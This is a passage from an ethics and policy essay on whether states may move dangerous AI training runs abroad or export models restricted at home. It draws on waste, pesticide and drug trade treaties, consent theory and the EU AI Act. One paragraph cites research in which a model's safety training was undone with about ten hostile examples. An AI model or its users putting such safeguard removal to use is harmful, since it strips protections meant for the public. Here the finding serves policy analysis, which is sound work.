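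A state's reason for refusing a risk therefore matters more than the refusal itself. A government that turns down a training run because the local grid is full can offer the run to a country with spare power without applying a double standard. But if it turns down the run because the model might escape control, its objection is to the model and still applies abroad unless the new site is safer.

### Whether a state may put its own people first

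Most people think governments may favour their own citizens, and all governments do. They spend taxes on their own schools and hospitals and only a little on other countries'. Philosophers who want equal concern for everyone still have to account for the intuition behind this. Shrader-Frechette describes a father outside a burning building who can reach either his own child in one room or two other children in another. Under a rule that counts only the number of lives, he should save the two. She treats this as a problem for the rule, since he has a parental duty to save his own child.

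A father may rescue his own child from a fire first, but few people would let him throw another child into the fire to get his own out. If a government's duty to its citizens resembles a father's, it may protect them first but may not endanger foreigners for their sake.

Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a man on a hillside. He may step out of the way, even though it will then hit someone behind him, but most people think he may not push it onto a path where it will hit someone who was safe. A state that only bans a dangerous training run is like the man who steps aside, even if the developer then goes elsewhere. If the state also pays another country to host the run, it is closer to the man who pushes the boulder. Defenders of partiality can reply that a government, unlike the man on the hill, has promised to protect its people. Whether such a promise could ever justify harming outsiders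 is disputed, though it would be odd if people could gain a right to harm others merely by promising each other to do it.

A state may even need to be more careful with foreigners than with its own people. Haines argues that a society's main institutions can provide a basis for inferring that its members would consent to the risks it creates. A citizen who lives near a motorway also uses roads, votes on transport policy and can go to court. People in another country usually have none of these ties to the sending state, so the inference is weaker for them. On this view, a government might fairly expose its own citizens to a moderate risk for the common good but have no right to expose foreigners to the same risk.

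The history between rich and poor states makes the problem worse. In *Global environment and international inequality*, a later essay on environmental costs, Shue observes that rich states have long imposed unequal terms on poor ones because they rarely needed the poor states' voluntary cooperation. A rich state that asks a poor one to host a danger should therefore expect suspicion. This history is also a reason to check whether "favouring our own citizens" means anything more than using an old advantage.

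### Imposing a danger and failing to prevent one

The claim that a state imposes the danger depends on a distinction between harming people and failing to help them. Lichtenberg's *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”* examines this distinction through the case of a child drowning in a pond. A bystander ought to wade in to save the child. Someone who pushed the child in has the same reason to do so, and also a second reason, which is that he caused the emergency. In this sense the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help.

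Lichtenberg concludes that the additional reason does not show how much stricter the duty is. If the bystander already has a very strong reason to save the child, the push may add little. A government that says "we did not cause this, we only failed to stop it" could therefore still have done something seriously wrong, particularly if stopping it would have been easy.

She also doubts that the line between the two is as clear as it used to be. In the classic picture of harm, one person's action is enough to injure someone nearby. In many modern harms, no single person causes the whole effect. Drivers contribute to climate change, for example, and shoppers may buy clothes from factories that mistreat workers. They often know little about their part, have almost no control over the process and find it hard to avoid taking part, so they rarely feel guilty.

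The buyer, the developer and the host state's regulator all make decisions between a chip sale and any accident, and the seller can point to each of them. But a government has less excuse than a shopper who contributes little to a harm and may not know about it. Before licensing the export of 100,000 advanced chips to one company, a state can ask what they are for, set conditions or refuse. It also knows in advance that its contribution would be large.

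Funding a training run abroad that the state bans at home is much closer to causing harm than to failing to prevent it, especially if the run would not happen without the money. Letting a company leave is usually closer to failing to prevent harm, but a government that subsidizes the move or negotiates the site for the company has done more than that.

Sellers often say that if they refuse, somebody else will supply the same thing. If so, refusing saves nobody, and on a strict view the sale leaves the victims no worse off. Lichtenberg answers the similar claim that one person's consumption makes no difference by arguing that small changes in behaviour still have at least small effects, and that other people may copy them. She also distinguishes harms that arise only when many people act, such as those from burning fuel, from acts that each involve a wrong, such as buying stolen goods. A person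 has a reason to avoid the second kind of act even if others would do it anyway. Funding a training run that one's own regulators consider reckless seems to be like buying stolen goods, while selling ordinary amounts of computing power seems closer to burning fuel.

Only a few suppliers sell frontier chips, so a government's refusal to allow a sale could have much more effect than a shopper's refusal to buy. But a rival could also make the sale instead, in which case the argument depends on facts about the market.

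### When the host is better off

Host governments often want the project. Suppose it brings the host benefits worth 10 units and expected harm worth 6, while the sender gains 50. The host gains 4 units on net, so it would rather have the project than nothing. If the sender may refuse to offer the project at all, it is hard to see how offering it could be worse than staying away. Defenders of sweatshops (factories in poor countries with low pay and bad conditions) have long argued similarly that the companies did not have to hire anyone and that the workers chose the jobs because their alternatives were worse.

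Critics compare the project with a safer version of it. Suppose the sender could spend 5 units on protections that cut the harm from 6 to 1. The host would then gain 9 and the sender 45. If the sender skips the protections because it knows the host will settle for a gain of 4, it takes advantage of the host's weak position. Philosophers call this mutually beneficial exploitation because both sides gain but the host still has a complaint about the terms.

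*Sweatshops, Structural Injustice, and the Wrong of Exploitation* (2019) grants sweatshop defenders' central claim about voluntary and mutually beneficial deals, but still concludes that companies wrongfully exploit at least many sweatshop workers. It argues that, in an unjust world, multinational corporations have duties to help the global poor whether or not they hire them, so they cannot present a bad job as a favour. The same would hold for a rich state that already owes a poor one assistance, for example because it has caused much of the climate damage there. The argument would be harder to apply to a deal between Washington and Abu Dhabi, where both sides are wealthy and bargain hard.

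Dangerous work raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Hughes (2018) explains in *Paying People to Risk Life or Limb* that most scholars agree employers should tell people about the risks of a job. Some think informed consent is enough to make the work ethical, while others also demand fair hazard pay. But a miner accepts a risk to his own body and collects the pay himself, whereas a government that accepts a hazardous project takes the money on behalf of people who may never see it, so its consent has to be judged separately.

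The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), the International Labour Organization's reference work on occupational health, assesses waste shipments by who takes the risks and who gets the benefits. In 2006 a tanker chartered by the oil trader Trafigura brought chemical waste to Abidjan in Ivory Coast, where it ended up in the main landfill and near poor neighbourhoods. At least ten people died and thousands fell ill, according to a press report that Giampetro-Meyer cites. Any payment for disposing of the waste benefited "the host" only in a very loose sense.

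Shrader-Frechette argues that people who benefit from an unjust distribution of pollution can defend it only by showing that natural causes alone produced it, that the victims receive adequate compensation, or that no workable alternative exists. Otherwise they should withdraw or make up for their gains by helping to reform the system. A sending state arranged the project itself, so it can't cite natural causes and has to rely on compensation or the lack of an alternative.

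A company can usually run the project abroad with the same protections as at home instead. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, leading corporations announced that they now applied uniform standards of worker and environmental protection worldwide. Castleman (2016), in *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, wants them also to take responsibility for their separate suppliers, contractors, distributors and licensees, because a company can otherwise keep its promise by having others do the dangerous work. AI developers rent much of their computing power, so a pledge that covered only their own buildings would miss much of the problem. Warning the host country is not a substitute for these protections. By 1984 half a dozen American laws required companies to notify importing governments, or get their express consent, before exporting products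 banned or severely restricted at home, but Multinational Monitor (1984) called such measures only a partial answer for developing countries.

Uniform standards would remove much of the complaint about exploitation, but they would not help if the state considers the activity too dangerous under any available protection. The argument from mutual benefit also covers only the parties to the deal, which is a serious limitation for AI. If a model trained in the host state could cause harm in a third country, people there carry part of the risk and receive none of the 10 units.

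### Ethics dumping

In research ethics, "ethics dumping" means exporting ethically dubious practices from a privileged setting, where the rules forbid them, to one with weaker oversight. A typical case is a drug trial in a poor country that exposes patients to risks a stricter ethics committee would have rejected, even though those patients may never get the finished drug.

Bélisle-Pipon and Victor (2024) report in *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence* that TRUST, a project the European Union funded to counter ethics dumping, connected the term with dumping in trade, where a large company sells at a very low price until it has driven out local competitors. Both practices involve a powerful outsider who harms a market or community that can't defend itself, but the comparison is loose because a researcher who goes abroad to escape an ethics committee has no rivals to drive out.

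They also cite Liao and colleagues (2023), whose work on China uses two well-known scandals as examples. In one, researchers fed genetically modified "golden rice" to Chinese children. In the other, a scientist used CRISPR to create babies with edited genes. The rice study fits the idea of export well because an American university led it, but the gene editing fits less well because a Chinese scientist did it in his own country. Liao and colleagues add that ethics dumping is often deliberate but can also happen by accident, when researchers don't understand the place where they work.

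Bélisle-Pipon and Victor carry the idea over to AI by widening it. They describe four groups who pass ethical responsibility to people poorly equipped to handle it:

- developers, who build their own values into systems that users cannot inspect
- authors of ethics guidelines, who write principles too vague to apply
- institutions, which adopt AI systems without evaluating them
- policymakers, who set rules without consulting the people who must follow them

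Their example for developers is OpenAI's decision not to add a watermark that would have made ChatGPT's text easier to identify. The company had worked on the watermark for about a year, but almost 30 percent of the users it surveyed said they would use ChatGPT less if it had one. Teachers and publishers then had to find their own ways to detect machine-written text.

The complaint is fair, but it stretches "ethics dumping" far beyond its original meaning. Nobody had forbidden OpenAI to release unmarked text in the United States, and the burden fell on American teachers as much as on anyone abroad. If the term covers every case of leaving users to deal with a problem, it no longer identifies the wrong in the drug trials, where researchers went to another country to escape a rule.

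The narrower meaning is more useful for analyzing offloading. A government that bans experiments with self-improving AI systems and then finances them in a country with no AI regulator would be doing what the drug companies did. Research ethics committees exist to protect people, so a researcher who avoids one can't easily claim to have skipped only paperwork. The same applies to a developer who avoids a safety review of a training run, if the review really tests for danger.

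### A hazard that comes back

Even someone who cares nothing for foreigners can have a reason not to export certain hazards, because the harm can return home. Campaigners against pesticides noticed this decades ago, when chemicals that rich countries had banned came back to them as residues on imported food. A global AI hazard would return more directly, since it doesn't depend on imports. A government that bans a training run as too dangerous and then funds it abroad therefore leaves its own people exposed, which is a prudential argument against doing so, in addition to the moral one.

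The two arguments sometimes lead to different conclusions. In the earlier worked example, the sending state gained from a transfer even when the global harm doubled, because it got rid of the local harm. Advocates of caution who appeal only to self-interest will therefore fail to persuade some of the governments that would gain from a transfer.

AI also complicates the moral argument because a dangerous training run in Pennsylvania already endangers people in Mexico, whereas an asbestos plant in Pennsylvania does them little harm until someone moves it there. If foreigners have an equal claim not to be harmed, that counts against hosting the run at home as well as against sending it abroad, so a state does not meet its duties to other countries simply by keeping its risks on its own soil.

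Sometimes the premise could even favour a transfer. In the same example, suppose that better supervision at the new site halves the global harm, and that the host and the sender each bear a fifth of that harm. The host's expected harm rises from 0.2 to 0.4, because the local hazards now fall on it. The sender's falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and that of all third states together from 0.6 to 0.3. Equal concern for all foreigners does not settle whether to move the run, since the host would lose and third states would gain. However, the sender gains twice as much as the host loses, so it could pay the host for the extra risk and still be better off, if the host agreed.

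## The consent of the host state and its people

A host government's signature can make the transfer of a hazardous AI project permissible only if the officials who sign know the danger, are free to refuse, speak for the people exposed and can withdraw. Similarly, a signed consent form does not permit a surgeon to operate if the surgeon lied about the risks, threatened the patient or got the signature from a stranger, or to continue after the patient says stop.

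Haines (2016), in *Risk, Consent, and Externalities*, separates two kinds of actual consent. People consent directly when they agree explicitly, soberly and with adequate information. They consent indirectly when their behaviour implies that they would agree if asked, as when someone boards a city bus and accepts the small risk of a crash. People living near a data centre under construction have usually done neither, so the case for hosting depends on whether their government can consent on their behalf.

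### Whether the host knows the danger

Many governments can't evaluate a frontier model themselves. The developer knows more, but it wants the project to go ahead. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, by Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), describes countries whose weak institutions already struggle with poverty and armed conflict, leaving little money or attention for the risks of new technology. It also lists high trust in technology as a vulnerability. Such trust may make officials too quick to believe a developer's assurances. These generalisations cover more than 130 countries, some of which, such as India, have plenty of engineers.

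A host state without its own experts could hire outside testers or ask the sending state for help. If the sending state has refused to allow the same training run at home, its regulators have already written down their reasons and could share them with little effort. A sending state that withholds those reasons can hardly claim that the host knew the danger.

Nobody, including the developer, knows how likely a catastrophe is, but that alone does not invalidate the host's consent. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug also accept unknown risks, but the researchers tell them the risks are unknown, begin with small doses and stop if someone falls ill. If a developer tells a host that the risk is negligible when it is unknown, the host has not agreed to the risk it is taking.

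### Whether the host can refuse

According to Haines, rich and powerful countries may obtain agreements through threats of economic punishment or pressure behind the scenes, in which case the consent is an illusion. One way to check for this is to ask whether a host that refused would lose only the project, or also aid, chips or military protection that it already had. If it would lose any of those as well, the sending state has made a threat rather than an offer.

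Poverty makes an offer hard to refuse but does not make it a threat. If it did, poor countries could never validly agree to anything. The complaint in such cases is that the terms are unfair, as in mutually beneficial exploitation. But offers and threats are harder to tell apart when one country depends heavily on the other. Abungu and colleagues describe Global South countries as having little bargaining power and relying on developed nations economically, environmentally and politically. A government that needs its creditor's goodwill may fear the consequences of refusing, even if nobody mentions any.

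The UAE is wealthy and other countries compete for its favour, so it can refuse more easily. But its promise to cut AI ties with China leaves it fewer alternatives in the next negotiation.

### Whether the government speaks for the people exposed

International law generally lets a government bind its country even if it was unelected. Haines doubts that this settles the moral question, since some governments do not represent their citizens and stay in power with foreign patrons' support. When such a government signs an agreement its patron wants, the signature is poor evidence of what the people want. A sending state that helps keep a ruler in power should therefore not rely on that ruler's agreement.

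Accepting consent only from democracies would be too strict, because it would deny investment to people who did not choose their rulers. Democracies can also fail the people most exposed, for example when a national majority approves a site in a district that voted against it. Most residents of the UAE are foreign nationals, who would have no vote even if the country held fully democratic elections.

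A more practical test comes from Haines, who holds that the consent of a society's members can be inferred only if its institutions provide adequate regulation, compensation and representation. For a data centre, this would mean that inspectors can enter the site and that residents are paid for damage and have some influence over the decision. An autocratic host could provide inspectors and compensation, which would give its people some protection. It would still lack representation, and a sending state could not make up for that by paying more.

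### Whether the host can change its mind

A data centre may operate for decades, long after the government that approved it has left office. The host can physically stop the work by cutting off the electricity. But by then it may have built power plants for the site and come to rely on the revenue, and the contract may impose penalties for stopping. A poor country that borrowed to build those plants can least afford to withdraw. So the parties need to agree in advance who can order a stop and who then pays the debts.

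Withdrawing consent removes most local hazards, because a closed site uses little power and water and is a less attractive military target. But it does not recover weights that someone has already copied, published or stolen, so the host can revoke its consent to a global hazard only until the weights leave the site.

### How three treaties require consent

Governments have built consent into the trade in waste, chemicals and modified organisms. The Basel Convention (1989) covers hazardous waste. Under the text in InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*, a shipment goes through these steps:

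1. The exporting state notifies the importing state and any transit states in writing, or makes the exporter do so. The notice covers 21 items, including the reason for the export, the process that produced the waste, the method of disposal and the insurance.
2. The importing state agrees, agrees with conditions, refuses or asks for more information, also in writing.
3. The exporting state holds the shipment until it has confirmation of that consent and of a contract for environmentally sound disposal.
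4. The company that disposes of the waste reports when it has received the waste and when it has finished.
5. If nobody can complete the disposal as agreed or arrange a sound alternative, normally within 90 days, the exporting state must ensure that the exporter takes the waste back.

If an exporter obtained consent by fraud or misrepresentation, the shipment counts as illegal traffic, and the exporting state normally has 30 days to have the waste returned or properly disposed of. Parties may not trade waste with non-parties unless they have a separate agreement with equally sound standards. Without this rule, exporters could avoid the procedure by trading with a country that never joined.

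The importing state's consent has never been sufficient under the Basel Convention. An exporting state must block a shipment, even one the importer wants, if it has reason to believe that the importer will manage the waste badly. It also can't transfer its own duty to require sound management to the importer.

The Rotterdam Convention (1998) covers hazardous chemicals and pesticides. The treaty text published by the Rotterdam Convention Secretariat (2014) requires a state that bans or severely restricts a chemical to report the action within 90 days. Once states from at least two regions have reported the same chemical, an expert committee decides whether to recommend it for the treaty's list. If the parties add it, each receives a guidance document and has nine months to say whether it will accept imports. Exporting states must then make their companies comply with these decisions. A country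 that refuses imports must also stop making the chemical for its own market, so it cannot use the procedure merely to protect local producers.

If a country does not answer, exporters generally may not ship to it for one year, unless the country has already registered or used the chemical or explicitly consents. If an exporting state bans an unlisted chemical at home, it must notify the importer before the first shipment and then once a year, but it does not have to wait for consent.

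A serious weakness of this procedure is that the parties can add a chemical to the list only by consensus. Insurance Journal (2011) reports that countries including Canada and Ukraine blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos that year, against the advice of the treaty's scientific committee. In May 2025 Argentina, Guatemala, Paraguay, Venezuela and Ecuador objected to listing formulations of the weedkiller paraquat. Uruguay pointed out that listing does not prohibit anything, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). At the same meetings, governments agreed under another treaty to phase out the pesticide chlorpyrifos, but days later could not agree to share information about it when it is traded. Some delegates found this "especially galling", according to IISD's *BRS COPs Protect Health and Environment by Making Visible the Invisible*.

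Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) counts 56 chemicals under the consent procedure. In 2023 some parties proposed a new annex that would have applied the procedure to chemicals whose listing had been blocked, but only among countries that ratified the annex. The proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority it needed. A similar list of dangerous AI systems would let any AI-exporting state block a listing and so deny importers even a warning.

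The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Centre for International Law, 2000) is the closest precedent for AI because it deals with new things that can spread by themselves. It covers living modified organisms, which have new combinations of genetic material produced by modern biotechnology. The exporting state must notify the importing state before the first shipment of an organism for release into the environment. The importing state should acknowledge the notice within 90 days and decide within 270. It can make the exporter carry out the risk assessment and pay for it, and it may refuse the shipment even if the science is uncertain. It may also change its decision at any time because of new scientific information.

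| | Basel | Rotterdam | Cartagena |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the importer decides | Each shipment, or regular similar shipments for up to a year | Future imports of a listed chemical | The first import of an organism for release |
| If the importer is silent | No shipment | No shipment for one year, with exceptions | No consent, unless the importer arranged otherwise |
| Changing its mind | Can refuse the next shipment | Can revise its answer | Can review its decision on new evidence |
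| Rights of third states | Transit states must normally agree | None | Warning and consultation after an escape |

The Cartagena procedure exempts organisms going to "contained use", such as in a secure laboratory that follows the importer's standards. Copying this exemption for AI would be risky. A training run in a guarded data centre resembles contained use, but the Hugging Face breach began in internal tests, so an AI procedure could not assume that a closed building contains the model. A host would need evidence that the containment works before it waived its right to decide.

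### What a notice about an AI project would contain

No government or research group seems to have proposed a prior-informed-consent procedure for training runs or model exports. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, discusses when export controls apply to algorithms, training data and models, but those controls leave the decision to the sending state and give the host no formal say. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) come closer in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome*, which suggests measures that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could take to keep dangerous models from being trained on their territory. However, a host would adopt these measures alone, and they would not require the sending state to notify it.

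A notice modelled on the Basel and Cartagena procedures might look like this:

| Subject | What a developer could state | What it could not yet state with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Number of chips, planned calculation, power and water use | Whether the run will need more than planned |
| Reason for going abroad | What the home regulator decided and why | How a different regulator would judge the same evidence |
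| Abilities | Test results for earlier models | What the new model will be able to do |
| Behaviour | Known failures and safeguards | Whether the model will follow instructions outside the tests |
| Security | Guards, access rules and audits | The chance that a foreign intelligence service steals the weights |
| Emergencies | Who can stop the run, and how quickly | Whether anyone will notice a failure in time |
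| Later use | Planned customers and conditions | What people will do with the weights if they get them |

The gaps in knowledge about a model's abilities and behaviour are the most serious. Abungu, Malonza and Adan wrote in 2023 that nobody could yet fully understand or guide how neural networks make decisions. A waste exporter can test its waste before shipping it, but a developer asking for permission to train a new model has no finished model to test.

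A single approval at the start would cover too much. The host could instead approve the start of the training run, review test results at agreed points, and decide separately whether the developer may release the model. Silence should count as refusal at each stage. The host would also need the right to stop the run between stages if new evidence appeared.

Delay would be a problem, because a 270-day wait could last longer than the training run itself. The Basel Convention allows one notice to cover up to a year of regular shipments, but only if the waste has the same physical and chemical characteristics each time. Successive AI models differ in the respects that matter, so yearly approval would suit routine work below an agreed scale much better than frontier training.

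Developers would also object to revealing trade secrets. Under the Cartagena Protocol, an exporter can ask the importing state to keep commercial information confidential, but not the summary of the risk assessment or the emergency plans. That division seems reasonable for AI too, because residents can check whether an evacuation or shutdown plan exists without seeing the developer's code. The Protocol also requires governments to consult the public, but in accordance with their own laws, so the public in an autocracy may have very little say.

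### Forbidding exports that the host wants

Some governments concluded that consent could not protect poorer countries from hazardous waste. In 1995 the Basel parties adopted the Ban Amendment, which prohibits Liechtenstein and members of the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from sending hazardous waste to all other countries for disposal or recycling, even if the importing country consents. The amendment took effect only in December 2019, and by May 2025 it had 104 parties, compared with 191 for the convention. It binds only the exporting states that have accepted it.

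The stated reason is that such shipments, especially to developing countries, carry a high risk of unsound management. A signature may not reduce that risk, perhaps because it does not meet the conditions of valid consent. Officials may not understand the waste, and the people who live near the dump may have no influence over those officials.

Competition between hosts is another reason for a ban. Suppose ten poor countries would all prefer that none of them took the waste, but each would rather earn the fee than see a neighbour earn it. An exporter who approaches them one by one will find a willing host. A ban gives all ten the result they prefer, so it is hard to describe it as an insult to their judgment.

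Critics can object that the ban is paternalistic, meaning that it overrides people's choices for their own good. A government with a modern recycling plant may have weighed the risks carefully and decided that it wants the material and the jobs. Any country that does not want waste can already prohibit imports, and Basel then obliges exporters to respect that decision. OECD membership is also a crude guide to the quality of a country's regulators, since Mexico and Turkey are members while Singapore and the UAE are not.

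The paternalism objection is weaker if the countries the ban protects have asked for it. At the 2025 meetings, Ghana, speaking for the African region, deplored the effects of electronic waste on Africa and called for the Ban Amendment to be put into practice. This shows that the ban is more than a rich-country idea about what is good for Africans, though it does not prove that every African government agrees, much less every recycler. The ban also restricts what exporters do with their own waste, and no country has an obvious right to receive another country's waste.

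For AI, a ban based on site conditions would be fairer than one based on a list of countries. A sending state could refuse to support frontier training anywhere that lacks independent inspectors, strong security and a tested way to stop the training. A poor host could then qualify by meeting those standards, with help if needed, and a rich host could be refused for not meeting them.

The objection that a ban is paternalistic is also much weaker when the hazard is global. Banning toxic waste exports to a willing country protects that country's people from their own government's decision, but banning a training run that could cause harm anywhere also protects people in countries that never agreed to the run.

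### People whom the host cannot speak for

The host state can consent for its own people at best, not for people in other states. A model trained there may harm people in a third state who have no vote in the host country, no claim on its compensation fund and no share of the revenue. No one can infer their consent from shared institutions, because they share none with either party. Haines gives the example of poor people in Bangladesh, who face great danger from climate change and have seen little benefit from the industries that caused it.

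In the earlier worked example, third states together bore 0.6 units of expected harm while the run stayed at home. If the run moves to a site where worse supervision doubles the global harm, their expected harm rises to 1.2. The host's own expected harm also rises, from 0.2 to 0.7, but revenue may make up for that, and the sender still gains. Both governments could agree willingly, with full information and public support at home, while third states lost more than the host did and received nothing.

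The treaties give other affected countries little say. Basel gives transit states a say because the waste physically crosses their territory, but a model sent over the internet has no comparable route. Under Cartagena, a state that learns of a modified organism's escape that is likely to cause significant harm must immediately warn and consult the countries that may be affected. This helps them respond but gives them no say in whether the organism should have been there. General international law adds duties to notify neighbours, but these don't give the neighbours a right to refuse.

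Asking every country for permission would give each one a veto. If 190 states decided independently and each had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agreed would be about 15%. Some would probably refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, as the Rotterdam disputes suggest. Haines adds that a veto can block a change that most countries want, such as a limit on emissions, so the lack of an agreement does not show that people consent to the risks they already face.

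Asking only the host has the opposite problem, because a developer needs just one country to agree. If ten possible hosts each had an 80% chance of refusing a dangerous run, and decided independently, there would be an 89% chance that at least one accepted. Governments influence each other's decisions, so these figures are only illustrative. The host's decision is still useful as a second check after the sending state's, and a refusal protects third states as well as the host's own people.

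Third states could instead help make common rules and agree to them in advance, without voting on every training run. Going by Haines's conditions, such an arrangement would need limits on dangerous work, compensation for people it harms, and representation for countries that host none of it. Until something like that exists, a host state's consent can resolve only its own people's complaint.

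## Exporting models that are restricted at home

A finished model can reach countries that never hosted a data centre. A government applies a double standard if it bars or limits a model for its own residents but lets companies sell or release it abroad. Lawyers and legislators debated the same practice for food, drugs and pesticides long before anyone exported AI.

### Figs, pesticides and drugs

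In 1931 an American court let a company ship 2,000 sacks of rotten figs to an Austrian coffee maker, although nobody could lawfully sell them in the United States. The buyer had ordered that kind of fig, and the judges presumed that it would make the figs comply with Austrian law before using them. A dissenting judge thought that a foreign destination did not make the goods lawful. *Hazardous Exports To The Third World*, a 1987 law-journal note, identifies this case as the source of the traditional American view that companies may export banned products. By then no court had overruled it.

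The same note describes how in 1971 an American company sold Iraq a mercury fungicide that was illegal in the United States. The fungicide coated wheat and barley seed, which people baked into bread. The note puts the deaths at more than 6,000, but that is probably the number of hospital admissions. The main medical study, published in *Science* in 1973, counted 6,530 admissions and 459 deaths in hospital.

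American law later relied mostly on weak notice requirements. An exporter of a banned pesticide had to get a statement from the buyer acknowledging the ban, but could then ship the pesticide before the importing government had been told anything. The Consumer Product Safety Commission could ban an export outright if the product posed an unreasonable risk to consumers in the United States, for example by being re-imported, but not if it endangered only foreign buyers.

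In January 1981, days before he left office, President Jimmy Carter ordered a stricter system. Companies could still export most banned products once the importing government had been notified, but "extremely hazardous" ones needed a licence, which depended on that government's consent. President Ronald Reagan revoked the order within weeks. His administration thought the notices would put American firms at a competitive disadvantage.

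Until 1986, companies could not export new drugs that American regulators had not approved. That year, Congress allowed such exports, mainly to 21 developed countries and only if the buyer's own regulator had approved the drug. This condition is easier to defend than requiring only notice, because a competent authority has checked the product on behalf of the people who will take it.

France has since gone further with pesticides. Since 2022, a law passed in 2018 has prohibited companies from producing, storing or moving pesticides in France if they contain substances that the EU has rejected on health or environmental grounds. Manufacturers objected that foreign buyers would turn to competitors elsewhere, so the ban would protect nobody. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, upheld the ban in January 2020, ruling that legislators may consider how activities in France affect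 the environment abroad. But the law covers only finished pesticides, so a company can export the pure active ingredients and mix the product in another country. The European Commission promised in 2020 to stop companies in the EU from producing banned chemicals for export, and held a public consultation on this in 2023.

### Different needs and equal protection

The insecticide DDT is the usual example of a product that one country may reasonably ban and another may reasonably buy. At a United Nations hearing quoted in the 1987 note, S. Ambalavaner of Sri Lanka said his government knew about the problems with DDT but had no alternative against malaria. He saw no need for rich countries to impose an embargo, since Sri Lanka could refuse the imports itself. Philip Leakey of Kenya disagreed, saying that developing countries often accepted industrial processes without knowing they were hazardous,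 because they had nobody to evaluate them.

Both men could be right about different buyers. The note gives little weight to the claim that export bans violate the importer's sovereignty, but it takes the charge of paternalism, familiar from the waste trade, more seriously. David Noble was less patient with that charge in his 1984 essay *Future Directions for U.S. Public Policy Initiatives on Hazard Export Issues*. He thought the free-market advocates who made it were mostly defending the freedom to exploit people.

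The DDT argument carries over to some AI models. A country with plenty of doctors might reject a diagnostic model that makes too many mistakes, but the same model might be better than nothing in a country with few doctors. The argument does not work for a model that a government restricts because it could help someone build a biological weapon. Foreigners have no special need for that help, and the danger could come back to the exporter's own people, as pesticide residues do.

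### Why a model is an unusual export

When a company sells access to a model across a border, the model stays on the company's servers and its answers go abroad. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that American export law already covers some of those answers. The law controls technical information about weapons and other sensitive goods, whether an engineer or a model produced it. The Law Reform Institute, a research group, asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of military equipment. Each model answered in at least one category with information that would probably need an export licence. The researchers did not test the answers by building anything, so their work shows that the legal problem exists but not how useful the answers would be to a foreign army.

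The article concludes that the exporter is usually the company that runs the model, because it decides who gets access and what safeguards apply. The company would not automatically escape liability if a user tricked the model. But it can hardly tell lawful answers from unlawful ones. Deciding whether an answer needs a licence can take an expert hours, and the decision depends on the user's nationality and location, which users can lie about.

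Weights are different because the seller loses control of them on delivery, and the buyer can remove the safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten hostile examples, for under 20 US cents. The paper notes that the method also worked on a model that customers could retrain but that stayed on the developer's servers. In that case, the developer can screen customers, fix the weakness or withdraw the service, but it can do none of this once the weights are on somebody else's computer.

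| Export | Can the seller stop further use? | Who can get it? |
|---|---|---|
| A shipment of pesticide | Only by recovering what the buyer has not yet used | The buyer and its customers |
| Access to a running model | Yes, within hours, though users keep earlier answers | Account holders, including some who lie about who they are |
| Weights sold privately | No, though it can withhold later versions | The buyer, and anyone who copies or steals the file |
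| Published weights | No | Anyone in any country |

A state cannot restrict a model at home for long if it exports the model by publishing the weights, because its own residents can download them too. It can keep the restriction effective only if it exports the model through controlled access or a private sale.

### What the EU's AI Act lets European companies sell

The EU's AI Act controls trade into the EU much more tightly than trade out of it. Under Article 2, the Act applies to any company that places an AI system on the EU market or puts one into service there, wherever the company is based. It also applies to foreign providers and users if the system's output is used in the EU. An American company that sells AI software to a German employer must therefore comply.

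Article 5 bans practices including social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, inferring people's emotions at work. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes these practices as inherently violating fundamental rights. Eight prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and two more will apply from December 2026.

The Act does not stop a European company from exporting such a system if the buyer and the results are outside the Union. Article 5 forbids placing the system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Article 3 defines "placing on the market" as first supplying a system on the Union market, and "putting into service" as supplying it for first use in the Union. A French company that sells emotion-recognition software to an employer in Brazil does neither, and the Act does not cover the employer's use because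 both the employer and the results are outside the Union.

The Act could still apply if the French company used the software on its own staff in Brazil, because Article 2 covers users based in the Union. It would probably also apply if the Brazilian employer sent the results to a client in Germany. It is less clear whether the Act applies when a European company runs the software on European servers for a foreign police force. The police force is probably the user in the legal sense, which would put the service outside the Act, but a court might disagree.

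The Act's safety duties for general-purpose models have the same limit, since they apply when a developer places a model on the Union market. A European developer could train a model, consider it too risky to release in Europe, and sell access to it only on other continents.

In December 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* called it a "flagrant double-standard" that the EU might ban technologies at home but let companies sell them to the rest of the world. Amnesty said that European companies had already supplied governments that used such technology against marginalised groups. It campaigned for an export ban, but the final Act does not contain one. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, still calls the omission a dangerous loophole. It also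 objects that the Act exempts systems used solely for national security, so some of the same technology can be lawful within the EU too.

One defence of the gap is that the Act was never meant to govern foreign policy. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha describes it as product safety legislation that harmonises rules so that AI systems can move freely within a single European market. On that view, foreign buyers should look to their own governments for protection. This is reasonable for products whose risks depend on local conditions, but not for systems that the EU bans because they violate fundamental rights. People in Brazil have those rights too, and a government that buys a surveillance system is unlikely to protect its people from it.

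Other EU law fills a small part of the gap. The EU's 2021 export-control regulation lets governments require a licence to export surveillance technology that may serve internal repression or serious human rights violations. But it covers items designed for covert surveillance, so it may not apply to software that openly scores workers or citizens. France's pesticide law suggests that a member state might act alone, but this is less certain for AI because, as Smuha explains, the AI Act prevents member states from imposing their own restrictions on AI unless the Act explicitly authorises them.

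### American policy from January 2025 to June 2026

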